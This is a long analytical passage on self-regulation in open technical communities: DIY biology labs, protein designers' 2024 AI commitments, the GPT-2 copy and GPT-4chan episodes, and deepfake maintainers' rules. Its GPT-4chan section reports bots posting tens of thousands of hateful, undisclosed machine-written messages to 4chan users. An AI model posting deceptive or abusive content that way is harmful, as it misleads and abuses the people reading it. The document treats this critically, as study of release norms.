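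Community laboratories can also punish their members. The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, a 260-page manual that leaders of these laboratories launched in 2020, describes immediate dismissal from a class, a temporary cooling-off period and a permanent ban. It also recommends holding members accountable for what they do outside the laboratory. But a ban has little effect on someone with their own equipment. Mehlman and colleagues suspect that such weak sanctions explain why comparable hobbies, such as amateur rocketry and ham radio, do not rely on self-regulation alone.

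For a while, amateurs who worked alone could get advice from a free service that DIYbio.org opened in January 2013, in which volunteer biosafety professionals answered questions. The service closed because liability insurance cost too much, and DIYbio.org itself largely stopped operating in 2018. Rocketry associations offer their members insurance, and Mehlman and colleagues propose something similar for biology. A volunteer board would review experiments and arrange insurance for the people who submitted them, which would give independent amateurs a reason to ask for a review.

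Suppliers have some control over what amateurs can obtain. After requests from two US government departments, members of an industry consortium of DNA manufacturers agreed to ship only to business addresses, not to homes or post office boxes. Amateurs told Mehlman and colleagues that the suppliers did not check addresses carefully. Manufacturers also screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is probably the more important safeguard because it does not depend on knowing who the customer is.

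The FBI moved from raids to cooperation. Its agents and leading amateur biologists briefed one another at conferences in 2011 and 2012, and by 2013 most directors of American community laboratories had a contact at the bureau. A director who was worried about a member knew whom to call, and an agent who heard an alarming rumour could ask someone familiar with the laboratory. Laboratories can therefore threaten to report a member to the FBI, which is a stronger threat than expulsion. The *Handbook* does not cover whether someone who learns of a dangerous experiment elsewhere should report it. Mehlman and colleagues want the community to make reporting an ethical duty.

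German law prohibits gene editing outside licensed laboratories. Canada's public health agency held national meetings for amateurs in 2016 and 2020, and amateurs there praised the agency in interviews with the sociologist Eireiner for *Make your own laboratory* (2025). Most of the British amateurs Eireiner interviewed had never heard from a regulator, though British regulators sometimes wrote to groups and got no reply. Local members called groups that looked active online but answered nobody "zombie spaces", and such groups can hardly enforce a code.

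### What surveys and interviews found

The Wilson Center surveyed amateur biologists online between January and March 2013, and Grushkin and colleagues report the results. They advertised the survey on the DIYbio.org message board, on laboratories' forums and through community leaders, and received 359 responses, which they estimated to be 8 to 12% of the community. Of the respondents, 82% lived in the United States and 19% had a doctorate-level degree.

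Only 8% of respondents (23 people) worked exclusively at home, a figure Grushkin and colleagues cite against the popular picture of the lone amateur in a garage. But 26% did at least some of their work at home, where no laboratory's rules applied. Most respondents had modest abilities. In the previous two years, about 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesized a gene. Twelve of the 210 who answered a question about biosafety had worked with Level 2 organisms, mostly human cell lines.

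On a scale from complete privacy to complete transparency, 73% of respondents chose one of the two most open positions. Three quarters wanted no additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future. One respondent suggested new rules if amateurs ever became able to make the poliovirus genome at home. These answers suggest that the community is not simply hostile to regulation.

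The sample probably favours careful and sociable amateurs. Someone with a dangerous project had little reason to describe it to a think tank, even anonymously. The people who ran the survey also had a stake in the subject, since Grushkin was a leading figure at Genspace and Bobe of DIYbio.org advised on the questions. Above all, the survey recorded what people said about their work and opinions, not whether they complied with the 2011 codes. Grushkin and colleagues acknowledge that not every amateur had signed up to a code.

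A decade later, *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* looked more closely at practice, drawing on 31 interviews and on observation of Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where amateurs worked on the coronavirus. The platform's leaders quickly recognised that some projects might be dangerous, set up a biosafety advisory board and published guidelines with help from outside experts. The researchers credited this partly to ten years of earlier work on biosafety, much of which had relied on outside money. As far as they knew, nobody had previously studied how amateur biologists handled biosafety in practice, so for more than ten years both critics and defenders of the codes had little evidence beyond surveys and anecdotes. In 23 interviews from 2020 to 2022, Eireiner also found a strong commitment to self-regulation, but warns that people who worked alone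 may be underrepresented.

### The self-experiments of 2017 and 2018

Josiah Zayner runs The Odin, a California company that sells gene-editing kits to amateurs. In 2017 Zayner injected himself on a livestream with DNA intended to make his muscles grow, but it did not work. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of a small company, Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself in front of an audience with an untested treatment for herpes. Eireiner mistakenly attributes this injection to Zayner.

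It is hard to show that either man broke the North American code. Both were transparent, since they broadcast what they were doing. Both were tinkering for peaceful purposes, and Zayner's kits widened access to biotechnology. They plainly violated only the clause on safe practices, and each could reply that he was the judge of what was safe for his own body. The European code would have given critics more grounds for complaint, particularly in its clauses on modesty and on listening to concerns, but no one was responsible for applying it.

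Several Canadian amateurs told Eireiner that people like Zayner acted without care for their own safety or anyone else's, and they wanted the public to distinguish community biology from biohacking. One believed that regulators trusted the community laboratories because they recognised that "we're not Josiah Zayner". This distancing protects a laboratory's reputation but does not stop anyone from experimenting. BioCurious could forbid injections on its own premises, and organisers could refuse someone a place at a conference. Neither measure would have hindered Zayner much, as he had his own company and audience. In August 2019 he suggested at a conference in Las Vegas that experimenters who worked with patients might consider moving to countries with less oversight.

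The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated in 2017 that it was illegal to sell gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, without its authorisation. The statement did not address self-experimentation. By early 2023 the agency had taken no enforcement action against any individual amateur. Mehlman and colleagues explain that it has no authority over products made without materials from interstate commerce, might need a warrant to inspect a home, and could not afford to police thousands of small operations.

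In 2019, California's legislature responded to Zayner by unanimously passing a law that requires sellers of gene therapy kits to label them as not for self-administration. *MIT Technology Review* reported that no product then on sale met the law's definition of such a kit, so the law probably had no immediate effect. The state and the FDA had powers that the community lacked, but used them mainly to issue warnings.

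### Why so little has gone wrong

Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories and no sign that self-experiments had caused serious harm. They conclude that self-governance is adequate for now. The norms may have prevented accidents because members learned safe habits and watched one another, or amateurs may have lacked the ability to do great harm, whatever their norms. The Royal Society of Biology partly accepts both explanations, since it thinks alarmed outsiders exaggerate amateurs' skill and overlook their culture of responsibility.

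The evidence that amateurs have limited ability is strong. Few of the people in the 2013 survey had synthesized a gene. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill biologists pick up by working beside someone experienced, and notes that amateurs without it struggled with even rudimentary experiments. Those doing more sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. One Canadian amateur also told Eireiner that DIY biology did not do very much, except in a few places. Others considered their laboratories safer than university ones because they were smaller and less well equipped.

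Amateurs who worked outside the laboratories had no committee to satisfy, and some openly ignored their peers, yet no disaster followed there either. This is rough evidence that lack of ability did more than the norms to prevent large-scale harm. The rules may well have prevented smaller accidents, such as spills and infections at the bench, but nobody has compared accident rates in laboratories and homes.

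In a community this small, a clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 4,000 people had worked for ten years, or 40,000 person-years, without a serious accident. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one accident per 13,000 person-years. At that rate, 100,000 amateurs would still average seven or eight serious accidents a year.

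Amateurs' abilities are growing. Mehlman and colleagues cite a science writer with almost no experience of genetics who modified bacteria in a weekend with a $209 kit from The Odin. AI may speed this up. Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) notes that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead more hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories to work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety systems, though most will mean no harm. If lack of ability was the main safeguard, amateurs' record so far is a poor guide to what these newcomers will do.

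### The protein designers' commitments of 2024

Scientists who design proteins with AI are professionals, but like hobbyists, many of them publish software that anyone can use and that they cannot recall. Their statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), began at an October 2023 summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and appeared on 8 March 2024. The institute's Ian Haydon told GeekWire (2024) that the explicit model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for work with recombinant DNA. A week after the statement appeared, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries. By April 2025 there were 186, so most had signed within the first week. They included the Nobel laureates in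 chemistry David Baker and Frances Arnold. Google DeepMind's researchers were absent at first, but two were on the 2025 list.

The signatories made ten promises. They agreed to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, support the response to disease outbreaks, and buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards. They would help improve that screening, evaluate their own software for risks, and work on better evaluation methods. They also agreed to hold regular secure meetings, report concerning research, explain the benefits and risks of their work, and revise the commitments when necessary.

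These promises are much more specific than "adopt safe practices". They emphasize buying DNA because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, which normally requires ordering DNA. They also include a duty to report, which the 2011 codes lacked. The signatories favor releasing software openly and would limit access only if an evaluation found a meaningful risk that they could not resolve. They insist that nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to restrict science. However, the developer normally decides whether a risk is meaningful and could easily underestimate it.

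Nobody checks whether the signatories keep their word. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and the statement lets signatories carry them out as they see fit. Haydon called implementation the next and most important step, and expected funders and publishers to help. They could impose real sanctions. For example, the statement suggests that journals might require authors to use screened DNA, which scientists who need to publish would take seriously.

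The promise to meet has led to the most visible activity. Rosetta Commons, an organisation of scientists who develop protein-modelling software, held a roundtable in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November. It also surveyed its members and used the results in a public comment on the safety of chemical and biological AI models (Rosetta Commons, 2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists actions that another group of experts recommended in January 2025, including DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, a former director of the institute also co-chaired a study of AI and biosecurity for the US National Academies that year.

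Safeguards are much less evident in the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in 1.4% of the biological models that were not language models. These figures do not prove that signatories broke their promises, because the surveys covered the whole field and many tools may carry no meaningful risk. A developer can also evaluate a model privately and decide that it needs no safeguard, but outsiders cannot tell whether that evaluation took place.

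Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, is on the statement's separate list of supporters, which is open to people who do not design proteins. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Grushkin and colleagues made a similar recommendation for amateurs in 2013, urging policymakers to agree with the community on benchmarks for tighter oversight.

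## Two language models and the pressure of peers: the GPT-2 copy and GPT-4chan

When hobbyists began copying large language models in 2019, they had no code of ethics to sign. One person could decide whether a model became public, and that decision could depend on how much they cared what others in the field thought. Two such decisions are unusually well documented. In 2019 the student Connor Leahy announced that he would publish a copy of a model OpenAI was withholding, then changed his mind within a week. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a model he had trained on posts from a message board full of racist abuse, and defended it against widespread criticism from researchers.

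### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which had learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and fake accounts, so it first published only a version less than a tenth of the size, then released larger versions in stages.

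OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. The comparison is loose, since no software patch can protect the public from convincing fake text. OpenAI could only gain time for discussion and for research on detecting it.

The delay also depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains why this was hard to count on. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at a single AI conference in 2020, and researchers build their careers on publishing. The methods behind GPT-2 were already in the literature, OpenAI had released much of the code, and the training text came from public web pages. The main obstacle was computing power, which would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to rent.

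### A student's copy

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that the copy had taken him around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied computing time, which he valued at about $43,000, through a programme that gives researchers free use of its specialised chips. Leahy told Shevlane that he had basically given up because he didn't have enough computer memory when Google's staff asked him for feedback on the chips. After hearing what he was building, they gave him a much larger machine.

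Another student who got the same help told Shevlane that Google wanted people to train such models on its chips, which for a while were easier to use for this than Nvidia's. So while OpenAI was asking for restraint, Google, a much bigger company, had a commercial reason to help people who ignored the request.

Leahy distrusted authority and at first saw OpenAI as a big company hoarding information. He also found the full-size GPT-2 more tempting because it was off limits. He had already published two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than any version of GPT-2 then public. On 6 June 2019 he announced his full-size copy in an essay of about 11,000 words. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and he asked readers to try to change his mind.

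### Two conversations

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted the essay. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, and brought up Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy liked the people he spoke to and took the dangers more seriously afterwards, but he still leaned towards publishing.

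He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely and whose work Leahy admired. Shlegeris granted that the copy would probably do little direct harm, but he cared about the habits that researchers were forming before anyone built something more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once. On 13 June, he posted *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, explaining why he would not release the model.

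### The case for a norm before it is needed

The argument in that essay does not require GPT-2 to be dangerous. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. At some point someone will create a model that is truly dangerous to publish.
2. Researchers need to have accepted norms of caution before then, since they are unlikely to agree on any in the middle of an emergency.
3. Present incentives work against caution. Careers and market share can depend on being first, and people who delay a release risk ridicule.
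4. To change this, researchers must respect one another's safety concerns, even those that later prove mistaken.
5. OpenAI had raised such a concern about GPT-2, and anyone who published a copy would be penalising it for doing so.
6. Leahy should therefore hold his copy back, whatever he thought of the risk from GPT-2 itself.

Leahy's argument depends mostly on the demand that researchers respect even mistaken concerns. The demand is reasonable because waiting gives researchers time to find out how dangerous a model is. If they deferred only to correct concerns, they would have to know the danger before deciding whether to wait. But a company could also keep a model to itself for profit, as Leahy had first suspected of OpenAI, and call that a safety concern. Leahy was asking people to tolerate a delay, not permanent secrecy, which limits the harm a false or insincere alarm can do.

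Repeated false alarms could still use up the goodwill that the norm depends on. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, who later compared the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

Leahy told Shevlane there was only a small chance that the episode would become a case study in setting norms, but he did not want to be the famous first person to break one. He had little to lose by delaying, so even that small chance was arguably reason enough to wait.

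Other researchers thought withholding was the greater danger. Rowan Zellers led a team that built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. He told Shevlane that if researchers could not study such models, they would have no defense when an adversary built a better one. His team kept its largest model off the public internet at first but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted them weakly, doing little more than searching for their names online, but the arrangement let researchers study the model without a public release.

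### How good the copy was, and who published next

Leahy had announced his model before testing it properly. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), posted the same day as his reversal, he admitted that he had let his training and test data mix. He produced a fairer comparison with OpenAI's help. The scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of words a model is effectively choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

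| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his copy was less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, although someone might have used it as a starting point for a better one. This makes his restraint harder to interpret, because nobody found out whether he would have held back a copy that worked. Some readers suspected that he refused on principle only because it was the least embarrassing way out. Leahy answered that the failure had tempted him to publish, because a weak model could do little harm.

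Ten weeks later, on 22 August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in computing time, which Google again provided. They reasoned that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called coordination "difficult, but possible", noting that nobody had yet published a model of that size.

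In September a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model and asked users not to promote violence or hate with it, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it wanted to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. Shevlane considers the result a partial success, since a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download anything comparable.

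Companies mostly cooperated. Hugging Face, then a chatbot developer, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the risk of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia built a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Shevlane suggests that corporate hierarchy helped, because managers can block a publication and public relations staff worry about headlines. A student with free computing time had no manager who could block a release.

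Any norm against copying has a serious weakness, because it works only if everyone who can copy follows it. If ten groups can build a model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 35%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the one who thinks the risk is smallest tends to decide for everybody.

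### GPT-4chan

Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working on open-source AI research. Kilcher used one of its models, GPT-J, as the starting point for his project.

Kilcher is an AI researcher who explains new papers on YouTube. He trained GPT-J further on posts made from 2016 to 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Other researchers had already published the dataset, which held over 134 million posts according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). The resulting model, GPT-4chan, reproduced the board's racism, antisemitism and misogyny. Kilcher then had bots post its output there without telling users that a machine had written the posts.

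Andrey Kurenkov gives the fullest account of GPT-4chan in The Gradient (2022). The bots made more than 30,000 posts over a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, and users eventually realised from the frequency of the posts that a bot was writing them. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment, along with a website where anyone could try the model, code for running it on a server, and the weights, which he put on Hugging Face. He did not publish the code for the bots. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face cut off access.

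### The argument on Hugging Face

Hugging Face gives each model a public discussion page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer started the discussion of GPT-4chan. KCramer accepted that someone might want to build such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post over 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected to the open download as well. She proposed controlling access to models that could do harm in much the same way as access to sensitive medical data, for which researchers commonly have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words.

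Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model. It thought researchers could learn from such a model and was satisfied that Kilcher had warned people about the content. It had turned off only the feature that let visitors try the model on the page. Several users replied that if the company thought the model needed a gate, it should not leave the files open while it built one. Another pointed out that people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times.

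On 7 June, Delangue announced that his staff had rushed out a first version of the gate (Fortune, 2022). Soon afterwards the company blocked all downloads indefinitely, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. By then several people had posted copies elsewhere.

Hugging Face had missed an earlier chance to seek a delay. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, when the gate was not ready. Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Kilcher might have refused, but asking would have been easy, and no one had downloaded the model yet.

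### The open letter and Kilcher's defenders

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Liang and Reich granted that it could be reasonable to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They condemned Kilcher for letting the bots post hateful comments and deceive readers, and said almost nothing about the downloads. They also admitted that the AI community had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models, so the signatories were helping to establish a norm while punishing a violation of it.

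Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that users of /pol/ expected bots and vile language. He accepted that publishing information always has some effect but doubted the effect was significant here, since he had kept the bot code private and most websites would block his method of posting. Some of his defenders thought researchers must be free to build such models to illustrate a danger. Another hoped critics would not bully independent researchers into silence. When Kilcher announced the model on Reddit as ykilcher, in *This is the worst AI ever*, most replies were amused or approving. One popular joke mocked researchers who withheld models for fear of toxic output.

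Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* also reported Kilcher's claim that the model was more truthful than any other GPT model. Kurenkov pointed out that both it and the models it beat did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the truthfulness test. He added that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants to build an abusive bot, and that a lack of documented harm after a few days proves very little. Kilcher's challenge was still fair when applied to the weights, because GPT-J and the dataset were already public and a competent programmer could have combined them. It was a much weaker defence of the bots, which had already posted 30,000 messages to real people.

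Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after the exchange. Kilcher condemned them, but they may have discouraged other researchers from speaking up.

### Why criticism changed one decision and not the other

People probably find it easier to drop a plan than to admit that they should not have carried it out. Leahy gave his critics 25 days' notice before he planned to publish, and they persuaded him not to within seven. Kilcher's critics first heard of the project after the bots had posted and the weights were online, when they could hope for little more than an apology and the removal of one copy among several.

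Leahy and Kilcher also felt differently about the people who objected. Leahy admired Shlegeris's institute and was surprised and grateful that OpenAI's staff took him seriously. Their standing probably made him listen more carefully, but it can't be the whole explanation, because he came away from the call with OpenAI still inclined to publish. Kilcher had often criticised AI ethics researchers and partly expected their anger. His audience liked the video, which became his fifth most viewed. Disapproval from outside that audience brought him attention and perhaps some credit.

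Hugging Face could act against Kilcher without persuading him, though only after the first thousand or so downloads. Leahy had not yet uploaded his full-size model, so a host had nothing to remove. Google could have refused him computing time, but it wanted people to use its chips. When the Brown students asked for the same help, Google's staff gave it and asked them only to release their model quietly.

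The cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The Brown students offer a rough check on whether conversation mattered, since they copied the same model in the same summer with the same free chips, but never discussed their plans with Clark's team. They wrote to the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and got no reply. A call might have changed their minds, but they had a considered argument for publishing and might well have kept to it.

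### What became of the 2019 norm

EleutherAI soon set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. EleutherAI argued that safety researchers without much money needed direct access to large models. It also thought OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Because well-funded groups were already building their own, EleutherAI considered it futile to try to keep the technology from bad actors. Developers of face-swapping software have similarly argued that their technology was inevitable.

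The volunteers still said they would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters (several thousand times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. But this rule differs from the one in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, where Leahy deferred to OpenAI's concern in 2019 without deciding whether it was correct. EleutherAI assessed the danger for itself and went ahead despite OpenAI's caution.

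Later releases greatly weakened the original case for withholding a model like GPT-2. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, is dozens of times larger. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, beat GPT-2's overall score on a set of standard tests after about three hours of training that cost $73, compared with his estimate of about $43,000 for OpenAI's original training run. Supporters of a norm against publishing such a model would now have to persuade almost anyone with a credit card to follow it.

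Companies still withhold some models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026). Mythos Preview is much closer than GPT-2 was to the dangerous model Leahy had in mind. Clark had moved to Anthropic by 2024, so there is at least some continuity of people between the two decisions. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it without anyone else's cooperation. Leahy wanted a norm for people who could build an equivalent and had no employer to stop them from publishing it.

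## Face-swapping projects whose maintainers set rules

Unlike Leahy with his copy of GPT-2, maintainers of face-swapping software can rarely decide whether others get the technology, because an anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available program and many projects have since built on it. The evidence on how maintainers' rules work comes mainly from one interview study and the public record of roop, a program whose founder gave it up in 2023.

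### Eleven interviews in one project

In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied how members of an open-source deepfake project, which they left unnamed, reasoned about the ethics of their work. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public position on misuse, so it is a good guide to what willing maintainers can do but not to the average project.

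The project's first leader copied the Reddit program to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a free-software licence that also covers any modified version someone distributes. No company backs the project, though it accepts donations. More than 500 people are often online at once on its chat server and message board. Members usually become leaders by contributing code or making impressive deepfakes, and each leader can make moderation decisions alone.

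Widder drafted an invitation with the leaders, and one of them posted it in the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, most of which lasted about an hour. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They had a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI. Some developed or tested the program, some moderated its channels, and others used it as a hobby or for paid work.

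This method probably missed the people the rules were meant to stop. Anyone the leaders had banned was unlikely to see the invitation, and someone making non-consensual pornography had little reason to volunteer. The sample also included no women, although Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count in which 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025) repeats an industry count in which 98% of online deepfake videos in 2023 were pornography. The researchers also watched the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub, but they relied mainly on what people said about themselves. The study is therefore much better evidence of how the rule-makers think than of how many users comply.

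### Refusing to help

On the project's GitHub page, the leaders say they publish the software for purposes such as art, political commentary and learning about AI. They say they won't support non-consensual, illegal or unethical uses. The project forbids sexual content in all its channels, and discussing it in the chat server brings an immediate ban.

One leader told Widder that he had no objection to pornography as such. But a man asking for help might want to use his wife's face, with her agreement, or he might have been secretly filming a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and the leader was not going to spend time finding out which. With a blanket ban, volunteers don't have to investigate, which they have no means of doing. The ban also hides some disagreement about what is wrong. Other participants thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent if nobody else saw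 it, although such images still count as NCII.

When someone asks for help with a forbidden use, the leaders often discuss the case privately and then ban the person. One leader called refusing support the best they could do. Refusing support has an advantage over other measures because a fork copies a program's code but not the volunteers who answer questions about it. It also doesn't conflict with freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. One participant said he had no need to teach anybody how to put a film star's face into pornography.

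The sanction affects only people who ask for help and are open about their purpose. A user who describes a technical problem without mentioning the video will probably get an answer. The leaders also knew of a rival project whose GitHub page sent users to a pornographic website's forums for technical support, so people they banned could get help elsewhere. Widder and colleagues write that the leaders' efforts are having clear effects, but they base this on users' belief that the leaders were doing all they could. They did not count bans or find out what banned users did next. They suggest teaching users about the harm to victims, partly because people who never need support may never encounter the project's norms.

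### The filter and the watermark

The leaders had discussed two measures but adopted neither. One was a filter that would detect pornographic images and block them from being processed. The other was a watermark, visible or hidden in the file, that would identify a video as a deepfake.

Many participants saw no point in restrictions that anyone could remove from the source code. Some online services filter nude pictures, but they process every picture on their own servers, where users cannot change the program. Others objected on moral grounds, saying that forcing restrictions on people would "actively invade our user systems". Another leader expected that if the project added a filter, someone would fork it without one and everyone would move to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators. The leaders would then lose the influence they had through the forum.

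One participant disagreed. He said people who want to make abusive pornography only want the result and are not very interested in how the software works, so a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", leaving only very good programmers. Widder took up this point in *Episode 4*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, arguing that stopping even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women spared. The 10% was only an illustration, since nobody had measured the effect.

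Their disagreement depends largely on whether each user has to remove the filter personally. If so, the filter should stop most beginners. But once one programmer publishes an unfiltered version, beginners can use that instead. The filter's value then depends on how well known the unfiltered version is and how easy it is to install.

Several participants regarded the difficulty of making a convincing deepfake as a safeguard. One contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program hard to use on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions. But one of the project's developers told Widder that he wanted to make machine learning as accessible as possible, and the leaders were working to make the results more realistic, which would remove this safeguard if they succeeded.

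### Four reasons for not doing more

Participants treated freedom 0 as a limit on what they could do about misuse. They thought the project could not drop the GPL, and a moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project" by cutting off free help and ideas. They were largely right about the licence, since changing it would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But a leader who regretted his lack of control had helped to choose that licence. Freedom 0 is a good reason not to forbid uses in the licence, but because it allows filters, it is a poor reason to leave the software unchanged.

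Inevitability was another common defence. One leader acknowledged that somebody had probably used the project to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have used a different app. That is plausible for any one determined person, but Widder replied in the podcast that deepfake software might not improve as fast without these volunteers, because many open-source projects are short of help. The argument also conflicts with the leaders' pride in opening AI to people outside universities and companies. If abusers could have used another app, so could artists and satirists, and the project deserves little credit for what they made. But if the project did bring face swapping to people who would not otherwise have had it, some of them were presumably abusers.

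A reading group that discussed the study with Widder started from a similar premise but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Day's summary, which shares the study's title, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, the members thought that people will use a tool for bad things if they can, but did not think this absolved developers of responsibility.

Some participants said that the software was just a tool. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others compared it to Photoshop, though one of them conceded that face swapping is more powerful and has more potential for harm. Widder answers that design makes some uses easier than others. A gun, for example, can be thrown like a frisbee but works badly as one. The paint comparison also fails because a paint manufacturer has no reason to think that most published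 paintings are abusive. The 96% figure covers videos made with every tool, so this project's own share could be much lower, but the figure still gives anyone who maintains a face-swapping program reason to expect some abuse.

The leaders' most original argument was that seeing plenty of deepfakes, in satire and elsewhere, would inoculate people against believing every video, so keeping the technology from the public "would do more harm than good". A participant imagined a world in which only a few rich studios had Photoshop and the public had no reason to doubt a doctored photograph. This is a reasonable argument about political forgeries, though the interviews cannot show whether familiarity makes viewers more careful. Inoculation would do almost nothing for a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video, since she may suffer anxiety or lose her job even if everyone who sees it knows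 it is fake. General distrust also has a downside, and one participant was frightened of a future in which nobody could trust video evidence.

### Where the rules came from

Before the leaders wrote their rules, the press had linked the project with non-consensual pornography. Google had dropped it from search results, GitHub had made visitors log in to see it, and Discord, which hosts its chat server, had banned some members. One leader told Widder that the public statements were a response to the delisting and blocking. The leader also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads. He adopted a code of conduct partly to defend the project's reputation and partly because GitHub required one before it would remove the login requirement.

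Another leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement: "We just all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts may be true, since people who already agreed may still have needed outside pressure to write anything down. The code of conduct is harder to credit to the community alone, because GitHub required it.

The refusal to help looks more like self-governance, since Widder and colleagues do not report that any host demanded it. Members had their own reasons, including concern about consent and the reputation of their craft. Professional deepfake makers wanted clients and resented the stigma, and many had started calling their work "synthetic media". One participant said this was largely why the community was hostile to people who asked for pornographic tips.

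Concern for a project's reputation protects victims only when misuse becomes public. One leader said he would not feel particularly bad if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Such a video shared only among a few friends would pose little threat to the project's reputation.

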